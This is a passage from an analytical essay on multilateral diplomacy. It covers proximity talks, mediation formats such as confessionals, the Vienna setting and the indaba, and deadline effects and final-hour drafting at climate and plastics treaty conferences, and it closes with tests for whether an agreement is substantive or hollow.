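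The parties also argued about the separation itself. In December 1985 the Afghan foreign minister insisted on discussing the timetable face to face. His Pakistani counterpart refused, since a meeting would have implied that the Afghan government was legitimate. Cordovez said diplomats could negotiate the remaining differences over withdrawal, but not while the parties were still arguing about how to meet (Los Angeles Times' *Afghanistan, Pakistan Study Secret Plan to Break Impasse in U.N.-Sponsored Geneva Talks*).

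The main decisions were made outside the Geneva talks. Hashemi (2023) argues in *The Other 'Peace Process' on Afghanistan* that after 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union did the real negotiating, and Geneva became a formality. In February 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within ten months, whether or not anyone had agreed on a future Afghan government. The parties signed the Geneva Accords two months later. UN Peacekeeping also cites the Soviet wish to leave as a reason the talks concluded.

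Even at the signing, the Afghan and Pakistani ministers entered at the same moment through separate doors and sat on either side of the UN secretary-general, according to the Macau Daily Times.

Cordovez's work gave the Soviet Union a ready-made agreement for its withdrawal, which may have made leaving easier. But the war continued after the last Soviet troops left in February 1989. The mujahideen had taken no part in the talks, and both superpowers could go on arming their allies.

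### Dayton, 1995

The talks that ended the war in Bosnia followed 18 weeks of shuttle diplomacy (National Security Archive, 2005). On 1 November 1995 the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia gathered at an American air force base near Dayton, Ohio, for talks officially called the "Proximity Peace Talks" (National Museum of American Diplomacy). The Balkan delegations and the Americans stayed in four buildings around a car park. The chief American negotiator, Richard Holbrooke, could see from his windows whether Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president, was in his suite about 60 yards away (FAMA Collection, *Delegations Arrive in Dayton*).

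Reporters and participants disagree about how separate the delegations were. The Los Angeles Times' *A Balkan Accord* (1995) describes something close to house arrest for eight days, with the Americans carrying every message. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, remembered a looser arrangement. In an interview held by the CIA (1996), he praised having a remote place where leaders could reach each other but were "not right on top of each other every minute".

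The delegations settled most of the map through the Americans but could not agree on the last few pieces. The parties had agreed that Bosnian Serbs would have 49 percent of the land, but by the final weekend the Bosnian government had bargained this down to 46. Holbrooke recalls in *To End a War* (1998) that Milosevic accused the Americans of tricking him when he discovered the figure. The Americans then put him in a room with the Bosnian prime minister, Haris Silajdzic, and the two traded land until four in the morning. Their deal lasted 37 minutes, until another politician who had not taken part saw the new map, called it impossible and stormed out.

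On the last night, the Americans announced they would close the talks. Milosevic asked to see the Croatian president, Franjo Tudjman, without any American present. The next morning Milosevic proposed postponing a decision on the future of Brcko, a disputed town, and the Bosnian president accepted.

The deadline probably helped produce the agreement at Dayton, as did NATO's bombing that summer, Serbia's wish to escape sanctions, and the presence of three leaders who could make decisions. The popular story credits the Americans with winning by piling their luggage outside to make the others think they were leaving. A participant calls the usual account misleading in Axess' *Dayton Reexamined*, though he describes only the first ten days. Keeping the parties apart let the Americans settle most of the issues without constant quarrels, but much of the progress on the hardest ones came in direct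 meetings.

### Why separate rooms can help

The simplest advantage of proximity talks is that governments can negotiate without recognising each other. Pakistan negotiated for six years with a government it considered illegitimate, without having to talk to its minister directly.

Vagueness about the format sometimes helps too. In the late 1960s, the United States wanted Egypt and Israel to negotiate as they had on Rhodes. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Cairo Says It Would Hold Indirect Peace Talks with Israel* reported that Egypt said the Rhodes talks could not "under any circumstances" count as direct, while Israel pointed to direct contacts there. Joseph Sisco, an American official, saw an advantage in not saying publicly exactly what the formula had been. Both governments could then accept the same word. But Rabin wanted the Arab states to declare first that their purpose was peace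 with Israel, and no talks on the Rhodes model followed that year.

Parties can also deny an offer made in private. Pruitt notes that leaders can dismiss reports of a back channel as mistaken, or claim that the people involved had no authority to speak for them. Denial is harder in proximity talks because everyone knows they are happening. It helps if the chair asks each government whether it would agree if the other side did, since a government that answers "yes, if they do" has not made an offer.

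Without an audience, negotiators also have less reason to make speeches. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian diplomat who helped host the secret Israeli-Palestinian talks, estimated that negotiators there spent at least 90 percent of their time on real negotiation, while those in the public talks in Washington spent almost all of their time blaming each other. He was judging his own project, but the difference is believable.

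An intermediary can also hide who first thought of an idea. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford University, use the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent offers it. In *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), they discuss a study that asked American pedestrians about a plan to cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals by half at once and further over the following years. The researchers described the same terms to everyone but credited the plan to different people.

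| Supposed author | Thought the plan was even-handed or good for the US |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, the US president | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

If a chair presented Gorbachev's plan as her own and got the same reaction the analysts did, she would gain 36 percentage points. That is probably the maximum gain, because delegates often guess where an idea came from.

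The pedestrians may not have been irrational. Someone who can't work out how a 50 percent cut would affect each side could reasonably take Gorbachev's support as a sign that it suited Moscow. In that case, hiding the author would remove useful information as well as prejudice. A foreign ministry with its own experts can judge the terms, so it may depend less on the author's name.

A second study involved people who knew the subject better. Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. They compared two compromises, one to sell some shares immediately and another to sell them all in two years if apartheid hadn't ended. When students heard nothing about the university's intentions, 69 percent thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. The figure was 40 percent when they heard that the university was about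 to adopt that plan, and 85 percent when they heard that it was about to adopt the other.

Some people seem to value a concession less once they can have it. An intermediary can ask each party to rank several possible terms before it knows which ones it could get, and she can avoid presenting a compromise as a gift from the other side. Hiding who proposed the terms doesn't solve the problem, because the parties still know which terms are on offer.

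### The costs of negotiating through someone else

The parties depend on the intermediary to report honestly and fully. In most proximity talks, a government can't check how she described its offer in the other room. She may describe it wrongly by accident, or make each side sound more flexible than it is because she wants a deal. Holbrooke might not have lied to Milosevic about the land, but Milosevic still felt deceived because nobody had told him the running total.

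Longer chains of intermediaries are more likely to distort a message. Pruitt describes a chain used before the Northern Ireland peace talks of the 1990s, which ran from Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, to the politician John Hume, then to Irish officials, and then to British ones. If each of the three links had a 90 percent chance of passing on a message accurately, the message would have a 0.9³, or about 73 percent, chance of arriving intact. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging a written text before they treat anything as agreed.

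Private talks can also leave out people who can wreck the result. Pruitt warns that back-channel agreements may have too narrow a base unless leaders take time to build a coalition behind them. The same problem ended the 37-minute deal at Dayton and kept the Geneva agreement from stopping the Afghan war.

The parties may also understand each other less. In a study for the Maryland courts, Lorig Charkoudian and colleagues observed small-claims mediations, recorded what the mediators did and surveyed the participants before, after and again several months later. The larger the share of the session people spent in separate rooms, the more likely they were to report that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them into a solution or kept issues from coming out. By the last survey, more time apart was also associated with less consideration for the other person and less confidence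 that they could resolve the problem.

In a related Maryland study of custody disputes, parents who spent more time in separate rooms thought better of the mediator but grew less hopeful about working with each other. The parties' opinion of an intermediary may therefore be a poor measure of her success.

Neither study assigned people to separate rooms at random. Mediators may separate the angriest people, who might have done badly anyway, although the surveys taken beforehand help account for this. Neighbours arguing over a debt can usually sit in the same room, whereas for Pakistan and the Afghan government the alternative to separate rooms was probably no talks. The Maryland results support bringing parties together once they are willing more than they support refusing to separate them at the start.

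### From two parties to 128

A group of n states forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The CCW's 128 parties therefore form 8,128 pairs, far too many for each party to bargain with every other. If the parties each talk to a chair instead, they need only 128 channels.

One round of half-hour confessionals with 128 delegations would still take the chair 64 hours, or eight full working days, and she would then have to go back to them with what she had learned. She could meet the spokespeople for ten blocs in five hours, but a spokesperson may not know or admit that some members of the bloc would accept less.

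Conditional offers are also harder to make when there are many parties. The chair can ask each of two parties what it would do if the other agreed, but when there are 128, a state's answer may depend on what dozens of others do, and she can't ask about every combination. In practice she has to ask all of them about the same package, so her proximity talks become a series of confessionals about a chair's text.

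The World Trade Organization used confessionals in its search for a new director-general in 2020. It had 164 members and chose its head by consensus. David Walker of New Zealand, who chaired its General Council, and two colleagues met the members one at a time and asked for their preferences. Three rounds reduced eight candidates to one, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria. Members couldn't check the count, but the presence of Walker's two colleagues gave them some reason to trust it. The confessionals could identify the candidate with the widest support but couldn't secure consensus, and the United States blocked her appointment until a new administration took office in 2021.

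Choosing among eight people is also simpler than writing a treaty. In treaty negotiations, chairs have tried to reduce the number of delegations taking part without making the excluded ones suspicious.

### The Vienna setting and the indaba

In February 1999, talks on trade in genetically modified organisms collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia. The chair, Colombia's environment minister Juan Mayr, held informal consultations in Vienna that September. He seated spokespeople for five groups around a table and let other delegates sit behind them and listen. He drew coloured balls from a bag to avoid arguments about who would speak first.

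The groups reflected what states wanted from the treaty better than the UN's regional groups did. The Miami Group consisted of six exporters of farm products, including the United States, Canada and Argentina. Most developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group. The European Union and the Central and Eastern European states each had their own seats. A Compromise Group included Japan, Norway and Switzerland.

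Five groups form only ten pairs, so their spokespeople could bargain directly. The other delegates could also watch, unlike in a closed meeting of friends of the chair. That mattered because developing countries had protested their exclusion from small meetings at the World Trade Organization's Seattle conference in late 1999. Mayr used the "Vienna setting" again in Montreal in January 2000, and governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety on 29 January.

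The format made the talks manageable, but the groups still had to agree among themselves. The format also didn't remove the exporters' objections to the treaty. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina, all members of the Miami Group, had still not joined the protocol two decades later.

South Africa introduced another format, the indaba, when it presided over the 2011 climate conference in Durban. "Indaba" is a Zulu and Xhosa word for a meeting about a community's important affairs. The chair gathers leading delegates in one room and asks them to stop repeating their positions, state the limits they can't cross and suggest solutions that might work for everyone. France used indabas at the Paris climate conference in 2015.

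An indaba lacks the secrecy that makes proximity talks useful. In a confessional, a delegate can tell the chair that her government's red line is less firm than it sounds, but in an indaba she has to describe it in front of opponents and allies, which gives her reason to exaggerate it and makes it embarrassing to cross later. But delegates in an indaba hear one another's reasons directly, so they don't have to trust the chair's account of them. If the chair holds confessionals first, she will know which red lines raised in the indaba are new.

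## Last-stage drafting in climate and plastics talks

By the last days of a conference, a good chair knows roughly what each party could accept, but delegates often refuse wording that they will accept a few days later. Many of the changes that decide whether a text passes therefore come in the final days or hours, when everyone is tired and may have only minutes to read them.

### Why concessions come at the end

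Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied this pattern in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Pairs of people bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of a prize, and the two bargainers' prizes could differ in value. The pairs had about ten minutes, and neither person could win anything if they ran out of time. Across four experiments, roughly 40 percent of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. Changing the bargaining conditions affected the terms of the deals far more than their timing.

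Lawsuits also tend to settle late. In one sample that Gerald Williams described in 1983, 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

A delegate who concedes early gives up the chance that the other side will concede first. In the earlier example, country A would be 2 points better off than with no deal if it settled for seven inspections a year, and 6 points better off if it got the nine it is demanding. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that B will accept nine today. If A can still settle for seven tomorrow, holding out is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points, so it should wait. If the talks really end tonight, holding out is worth only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points, so A should take seven.

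Suppose A thinks there is a chance, p, that the chair will add a day. Holding out is then worth 1.8 + 1.4p, which is more than 2 if p is above one in seven (about 14 percent), so even a small chance of an extension gives A a reason to hold out. Climate conferences usually overrun (the 2025 one in Belém, Brazil, closed 27 hours late, according to Devex), so few delegates expect them to end on time.

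Extra time isn't always wasted, however. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, distinguish two ways a deadline can go wrong. In stalling, the parties stop making concessions for a while and start again just before the end, so a later deadline only makes them wait longer. In a deadlock, they stop conceding for good, and an extension helps. A chair deciding whether to add a day has to guess which she is facing.

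Some concessions can't be made early because the people with the authority to make them haven't arrived. At climate conferences, officials usually negotiate for the first week and ministers join in the second. An official who handles carbon markets can't concede on them in exchange for money for flood defences. A minister can make that trade or phone someone who can.

A deadline is most credible when the chair can't move it. In 1993, after 123 governments had been negotiating on trade for seven years, the US government's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire. The leaders of the talks used the expiry date to set their own deadlines, as Tufts Magazine recounts, and governments reached a deal in December. The expiry date was not completely fixed, since Congress had already extended the authority earlier that year.

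I. William Zartman, a political scientist who edited *How Negotiations End* (2019), treats the endgame as a separate phase, which begins when the parties sense that the end is in sight and have to decide whether they want to reach it. One chapter, *Managing or resolving?*, refers to four kinds of closing behaviour: duelling, driving, dragging and mismatching. Broadly, duelling parties hold firm to the last moment, driving parties trade concessions to finish, and dragging parties slow down because they doubt they want the deal. Mismatching means the parties are doing different things. These categories describe behaviour more than they predict it, but they point to a problem for a chair, because a final ultimatum may move a duelling party but give a dragging one a welcome excuse to leave.

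### Changing the words

Late in drafting, negotiators often replace a word with a weaker one. In the closing plenary of the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, India asked for a "phase-down" of coal power instead of a "phase-out". Other delegations complained but accepted the change because they did not want to lose the whole text.

A qualifier can also weaken a commitment without changing the verb. An earlier Glasgow draft called for phasing out coal and subsidies for fossil fuels. The later version covered only "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that don't capture their carbon, and "inefficient" subsidies. Since the text did not define "inefficient", a government could keep a subsidy by calling it efficient.

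Chairs can also put off a decision while keeping the subject in the text. At the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the second-to-last draft contained only a request for clarity about the work of the UN's climate science panel, according to ABC Color's *La COP31 lanza el texto final con ligeros cambios como última baza* (2026). The last draft, released the next day, looked forward to an agreement on the timetable for the panel's next major report. This wording was more specific about what governments had to settle, but still left the decision to be made elsewhere.

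A government that can't remove a sentence from a text can use a footnote to limit its effect. At Belém, countries created a two-year programme on climate finance. They added a footnote stating that this did not prejudge how they would carry out the previous year's finance goal, OGN reports. Donors could then accept the programme with less fear that it would reopen negotiations over how much they owed.

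Another drafting technique is constructive ambiguity, wording that parties accept because they can read it in different ways. The final Antalya draft never used the words "fossil fuels". Its opening line recalled the "UAE Consensus", the outcome of the 2023 conference in Dubai, "in its entirety", as Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* explains. That outcome had called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels, so governments that wanted the phrase could say the draft included it by reference. Oil exporters could point out that the same outcome also endorsed carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. The Antalya draft was not adopted, and even when such wording does get a text adopted, it may cause trouble later.

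### Changing the procedure

When a conference's mandate expires at midnight, the chair can stop the clock. In September 1986, 35 states were negotiating in Stockholm over how to reduce the risk of war in Europe. Shortly before 11 p.m. on the 19th, their last day, officials stopped the clock in the hall. The delegates finished three days later and dated the document 19 September. Most chairs now let talks run past the deadline instead. This gives delegates time to finish, but it also leads them to expect an extension next time, which made holding out worthwhile for country A.

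Overnight sessions make it harder to hold out, because everyone loses an hour of sleep for each extra hour of argument. They also make it harder to consult allies or a ministry, especially if the ministry is in the same time zone and its staff are asleep. A tired delegate may concede something her government later regrets, or refuse a reasonable change because she can't work out what it means.

The boldest procedural move is to declare consensus over an objection. Governments never adopted the voting rule for the UN climate talks, so they can't fall back on a vote, and they have no settled definition of consensus. The president says that he sees no objection and brings down the gavel. At Doha in 2012, the Qatari president did this while Russia was trying to object to limits on the use of its spare emission allowances. Russia retaliated the following June by joining Belarus and Ukraine in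 demanding a formal discussion of how the talks made decisions. The dispute kept one of the two permanent negotiating bodies from doing any work for a two-week session.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

The 2009 and 2010 climate conferences are the standard examples of a bad and a good ending to negotiations. Before the 2009 conference in Copenhagen, the Danish hosts showed a draft to a few governments. The *Guardian* published it on the second day, and developing countries accused Denmark of preparing a deal that favored rich countries. Over a hundred heads of state and government then arrived for the last days. On the final evening, US president Barack Obama settled the remaining points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and announced the agreement before most delegates had seen it.

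Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, presided over the Cancún talks a year later. She repeatedly promised that there was no secret text, held open meetings to report on progress, and asked a pair of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work on each dispute. When she released her text on the last afternoon, delegates gave her a long ovation.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 |
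|---|---|---|
| Who settled the last disputes | About 30 leaders, then five of them | Pairs of ministers and the president's team |
| Time for other delegations to read the result | About an hour, in the middle of the night | Several hours |
| Who objected | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, among others | Bolivia |
| What the president did | Let the conference "take note" of the text | Recorded the objection and declared the text adopted |

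Espinosa told Bolivia that consensus did not give one country a veto. She could declare consensus over its objection partly because nearly every other country supported her, and partly because the agreement would work without Bolivia, whose emissions are small. If China had been the only country to object, declaring consensus would have been pointless.

Kai Monheim argues in *The ‘power of process’* (2016) that power and interests stayed largely constant between the two conferences, and that how the hosts and the UN managed the talks explains much of the difference. In a policy paper, Monheim says good organisers can get negotiators to explain the interests behind their positions. That gives the parties more to work with in putting together a deal, and may make them more willing to consider new solutions. In his view, people negotiate best in open, inclusive talks with people they trust.

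But Espinosa's text in Cancún also built on Copenhagen. It included the two-degree limit on warming and the promise of 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020, both of which were in the leaders' text from 2009. Her team gave these terms a legitimacy that Copenhagen had not, but five leaders had already done some of the hardest bargaining. Governments also expected less in 2010, since they had postponed the question of a new treaty.

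In an earlier thesis with the same title, Monheim (2013) adds two more pairs of conferences: the trade talks that failed in Seattle in 1999 and moved forward in Doha in 2001, and Juan Mayr's biosafety meetings in Cartagena and Montreal. Mayr presided over both biosafety meetings, which supports Monheim's case against crediting the chair's personality for the success. In all three pairs, however, the successful conference came second. Governments that have just failed to agree have more information about each other, a draft to start from, and more reason to fear blame for failing again. Any of these could produce a better result even if the organisers did nothing differently.

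A reviewer in Global Policy's *Book Review* found Monheim's argument persuasive for cases where states decide by consensus and their interests overlap only narrowly. This limit is sensible because a clumsy host may still get an agreement when the overlap is wide.

### Paris

France began studying these failures well before it hosted the 2015 conference. According to the LSE, whose Grantham Research Institute had taken him on as a visiting fellow, Monheim briefed members of the French negotiating team on Copenhagen in April 2014. A later study sponsored by the French foreign ministry credited transparency, inclusiveness and trust with helping to produce the Paris Agreement. The ministry had a stake in how its own conference was judged, but the record of the last week does show a different approach from the one taken in Copenhagen.

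Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, took over the negotiating text after the first week. He issued a 29-page draft on Wednesday, 9 December, and said that about three-quarters of the brackets had gone. Delegates criticised it that evening. On Thursday night he issued a 27-page draft that left alternatives only on the most difficult subjects, including finance and how to divide duties between rich and poor countries. Between drafts, Fabius used indabas and private consultations to test possible changes to the text. He had planned to finish on Friday but postponed the final text until Saturday so that his team could consult for another night.

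A government that disliked a sentence on Wednesday therefore had two more chances to change it, and by Saturday delegates were familiar with most of the 31 pages. Fabius presented the last version around midday and gave delegations several hours to read it.

American lawyers then found a problem in Article 4.4, which said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets to reduce emissions. Obama planned to join the agreement on his own authority, but a new legal duty of this kind would probably have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which he had no hope of getting. US officials said that earlier drafts had used "should" and that someone had changed it by mistake.

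The closing session started late while Fabius and others checked that the main groups would tolerate a correction. An official from the UN climate secretariat then read out a list of technical corrections in a flat voice, including the change from "shall" to "should". Fabius said that he heard no objection and adopted the agreement within moments. Nicaragua had wanted to speak before the adoption and complained afterwards.

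A single word could have ended the conference, or at least American participation. Developing countries had some reason to refuse the change or ask for something in return, because it loosened a duty on richer states. But they had little time to organise against it, and most of them wanted the agreement. The trust Fabius had built probably helped too, since a delegation that suspected him of favouring Washington would have found it harder to believe the word was a typing error.

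### The plastics talks in Geneva

The plastics negotiators arrived in Geneva in August 2025 with a draft by their chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador. Over the first days, delegates added their own proposals, and the document grew from 22 pages to 35. The number of brackets rose almost fivefold, to nearly 1,500.

On 13 August, the day before the session was due to end, Vayas issued a much shorter text with no article on limiting plastic production or on harmful chemicals. Panama, Colombia, the European Union and many others rejected it within hours because it left out the measures they wanted. Gulf states also rejected it, saying it crossed their red lines and did not narrow the treaty's scope enough.

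Vayas spent the next day in private consultations. Shortly before midnight on the 14th, he opened the closing plenary and adjourned it less than a minute later to the following day. He issued a revised text at about one in the morning. Its preamble acknowledged that current levels of production and consumption were unsustainable, but the text still set no limit on production and left more than 100 passages open. When delegates met again after sunrise, they would not agree to use either version as the basis for further work. The session ended without a decision on what the official draft was.

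In Paris, Fabius showed delegates a shortened text three days before the end and revised it twice, while in Geneva Vayas produced his with one day left and learned only then how strongly both sides disliked it. Vayas also relied on deleting provisions, as Burhan Gafoor had in the cyber talks a month earlier. Every major power in the cyber talks was willing to accept a modest result, but many states in the plastics talks saw the deleted article as the treaty's main purpose.

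Still, an earlier draft might have failed too if Colombia was right that a few states did not want a treaty. The response to Vayas's text did at least show that over half the delegations preferred no treaty that week to one about waste alone.

Vayas resigned later in 2025. Campaigners quoted in Interplas Insights' *INC elects new Chair of Plastics Treaty Negotiations* said that a lack of transparency had broken the trust of countries and observers. On 7 February 2026, delegates from 156 states chose Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him. AFP reported that they voted after trying for hours to agree on a chair, and that Cordano beat candidates from Senegal and Pakistan in a second round. A state can vote for a competent chair without wanting the strong treaty that some of his other supporters want, so one campaigner read too much into the result by taking it as a sign that very few countries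 oppose a treaty.

Cordano has tried to test his ideas long before the next deadline. From 30 June to 3 July, he held an informal meeting of heads of delegation in Nairobi, which had no power to make decisions. He said in The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair* that no subject was excluded and that he believed an ambitious treaty could pass by consensus. In August he published an informal text, "Aid to Negotiations". Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that he had put the word "production" in brackets or removed it. Cordano replied in Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty* that such choices belonged to the member states.

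More informal meetings followed in Bangkok at the end of September, and by 1 October Cordano thought a deal was possible in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). He has since issued a revised text that excludes at least some hydrocarbons, the compounds in oil and gas from which most plastic is made. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* condemned the text for giving up on reducing plastic. Heads of delegation will meet again in January, and the next formal round is in Nairobi in March.

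This schedule corrects one of the mistakes made in Geneva, because governments will have seven months to react to a text before they need to decide on it. But it also makes the process less open. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that some observers who want a strong treaty said organisers were excluding them. Criticism of the text is much the same as in 2025, which suggests that Cordano has improved the timing but has not found a new answer on production.

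### Antalya

At COP31, the 2026 climate conference, Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, was president and Chris Bowen of Australia led the negotiations. They proposed an "Antalya pact" to sum up the political result, separate from the decisions on individual subjects.

Fossil fuels had already divided governments in Belém. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) and its earlier report on Belém describe how the Brazilian president persuaded scores of countries to accept voluntary "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process instead of a commitment in the text. The first Antalya draft referred to fossil fuels and proposed 120 billion dollars a year by 2035 to help poorer countries adapt to climate change. The Hindustan Times reports that the fossil fuel wording disappeared on 19 November and that the second draft dropped the money.

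Delegates then saw no new text for more than two days. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that several developing-country groups had not heard from the presidency since the 19th and suspected it of consulting only rich countries. On Saturday, a day after the scheduled end, some delegations threatened to walk out. Turkey and Australia hurriedly brought the European Union and Saudi Arabia together, but they didn't reach a compromise (Prothom Alo, *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*).

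New drafts appeared early on Sunday. The final version softened a line on countries' use of carbon capture, changing the overnight draft's "accelerate" to "increase", and added thanks to all the previous presidents. Kurum said everybody could find something they wanted in it. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and several island states refused, and he declared that there was no consensus.

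Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network and relying heavily on unnamed sources, blame the EU for insisting on fossil fuel wording that over a hundred developing countries opposed. Unnamed sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Turkey had offered three compromise texts, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions, and that the EU had then objected to the provisions on trade. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said that oil states had hijacked the conference. None of these people was neutral, and the accounts could all be partly true.

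The failure is unusual because the states that wanted the strongest text blocked the pact. In the earlier model, such a state accepts anything stronger than the status quo. The EU's refusal makes sense if it thought the pact was weaker than the status quo, and in its declaration it warned of backtracking on earlier pledges. The EU also rejected the idea that consensus could justify a weak result, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

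Governments could also block the pact without losing much. The Dubai outcome stayed in force, and they had agreed on 36 separate agenda items, so the conference would still produce results. Blocking the pact meant losing only the measures that appeared nowhere else, such as a work programme on mountains and glaciers and a dialogue about what to do when warming passes 1.5 degrees. Splitting a conference's work into separate decisions protects most of it from a late collapse, but it also makes the main text easier to reject.

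Espinosa overruled a single country with small emissions. Kurum could not have done the same, because his objectors included the EU's 27 members, whose money and markets the talks depend on.

### All-night endings and small delegations

COP31 in Antalya was the longest climate conference on record. Delegates rejected the pact 44 hours after the official close, and Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports almost 50 hours of total overtime. Many delegations were leaving on Saturday, and by Sunday the presidency feared that too few would remain to take decisions.

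Small delegations suffer most when talks overrun. On the last night at Antalya, negotiators were working on at least six subjects at once. A country with three delegates could follow at most half of them, and only by going without sleep, while one with sixty could send a team to each room and still work in shifts. A poor country may also struggle to pay for new flights and extra hotel nights. If its delegates leave, they can no longer object, which is their main power under consensus.

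Something similar happened in Dubai in 2023, after another night of overtime. The president opened the plenary and within minutes declared the main text adopted. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, speaking for 39 small island states, then told him that they had not been in the room because they were still coordinating their response to the text. Delegates gave her a standing ovation, but the decision did not change.

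Defenders of late endings reply that negotiators settle nothing important without them. The deadline experiments partly support this, since people held back until the end even when they had only ten minutes and no ministry to consult. If a chair scheduled the last bargaining for Tuesday afternoon, everyone would probably still wait until Friday. Small states sometimes gain from the pressure too. Tuvalu in Copenhagen and the Marshall Islands in Antalya both got far more attention in the final plenary than they would have in the first week.

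But this argument shows only that talks need an end that delegates believe in, and that end can come during the day. Fabius's talks also ran a day late and included night sessions, yet he released his final text at midday and the conference adopted it in the early evening, with almost every delegation present. At Antalya, two nights of overtime produced no pact. A conference could keep the pressure of a deadline while guaranteeing a minimum number of daylight hours to read the final text, limiting how many meetings run at once, and paying for poorer delegations to stay. A shorter agenda would also help. Before the Belém conference, governments had proposed adding at least eight items to an agenda that was already full, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

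Governments know about the problem. At an online meeting in March 2026, some heads of delegation asked for a discussion of how the climate talks make decisions and for the full participation of every party (UNFCCC, 2026). After Antalya, Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, spoke of scope to "improve, modernise and reform" the process. Decision-making was on the agenda at Antalya, but the parties could not reach consensus on it and carried the item over to 2027.

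## What makes an agreement substantive or hollow

When the European Union refused the Antalya pact, it had to judge from the wording alone whether the pact would achieve anything. An agreement is substantive if it changes how the parties act, and hollow if they adopt it and then behave about as they would have anyway. Nobody can observe that change on the last night of a conference, but a delegate can estimate it by asking five questions about the text.

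### Five tests for the day of adoption

1. Does the text require conduct the parties would not have chosen anyway?
2. Is it legally binding?
3. Is it precise enough for a state to break it?
4. Could the other parties detect a breach?
5. Are the states that matter inside?

Whether an agreement requires new conduct is the most important of these and the hardest to judge. If a country already plans to close its last coal plant in 2035, a promise to close it by 2040 requires no change in its plans. Delegates can compare a text with what each state is doing or has announced, but a state may have announced its plan only because it expected a treaty.

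Governments can cite a binding text in court. Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention when it defended its tobacco rules before a tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The organisation's 2010 code on recruiting health workers from abroad is voluntary. Four years after its adoption, most informants questioned in four rich countries reported no significant policy change as a direct result (*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*).

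The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows why precision matters. It set tonnage limits for warships but did not define "naval base" or "fortification". *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) notes that one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. It was less clear whether Japan's building work on Pacific islands broke the treaty. The paper also cites a historian who thinks the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

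Negotiators can sometimes make breaches easier to detect by regulating something else. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though they were expensive. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars.

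A delegate can judge whether an agreement includes the right states by its members' share of the activity it regulates, rather than by the number of signatures. Most countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the United States, China and India have not.

A text can pass four of these tests and still be hollow. If every relevant state makes a binding, precise and easily checked promise to do what it was already doing, compliance will be high, but the treaty won't change what states do.

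### Why high compliance can mean shallow commitments

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They said that when states fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or changed circumstances. The remedies they proposed were consultation, technical help and openness about what each state is doing.

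Downs and colleagues accepted the record of compliance but not the conclusion drawn from it. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still play cleanly if it switches to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break, so high compliance might mean only that they have chosen easy commitments. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a commitment its depth, which they measure by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

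They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because cheating becomes more tempting as the commitments grow. Suppose the parties respond to cheating by suspending a treaty for T years. A state that cheats gains G once and then loses the treaty's yearly benefit, B, for as long as the suspension lasts. If δ is the value today of one point next year, the threat deters cheating when

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

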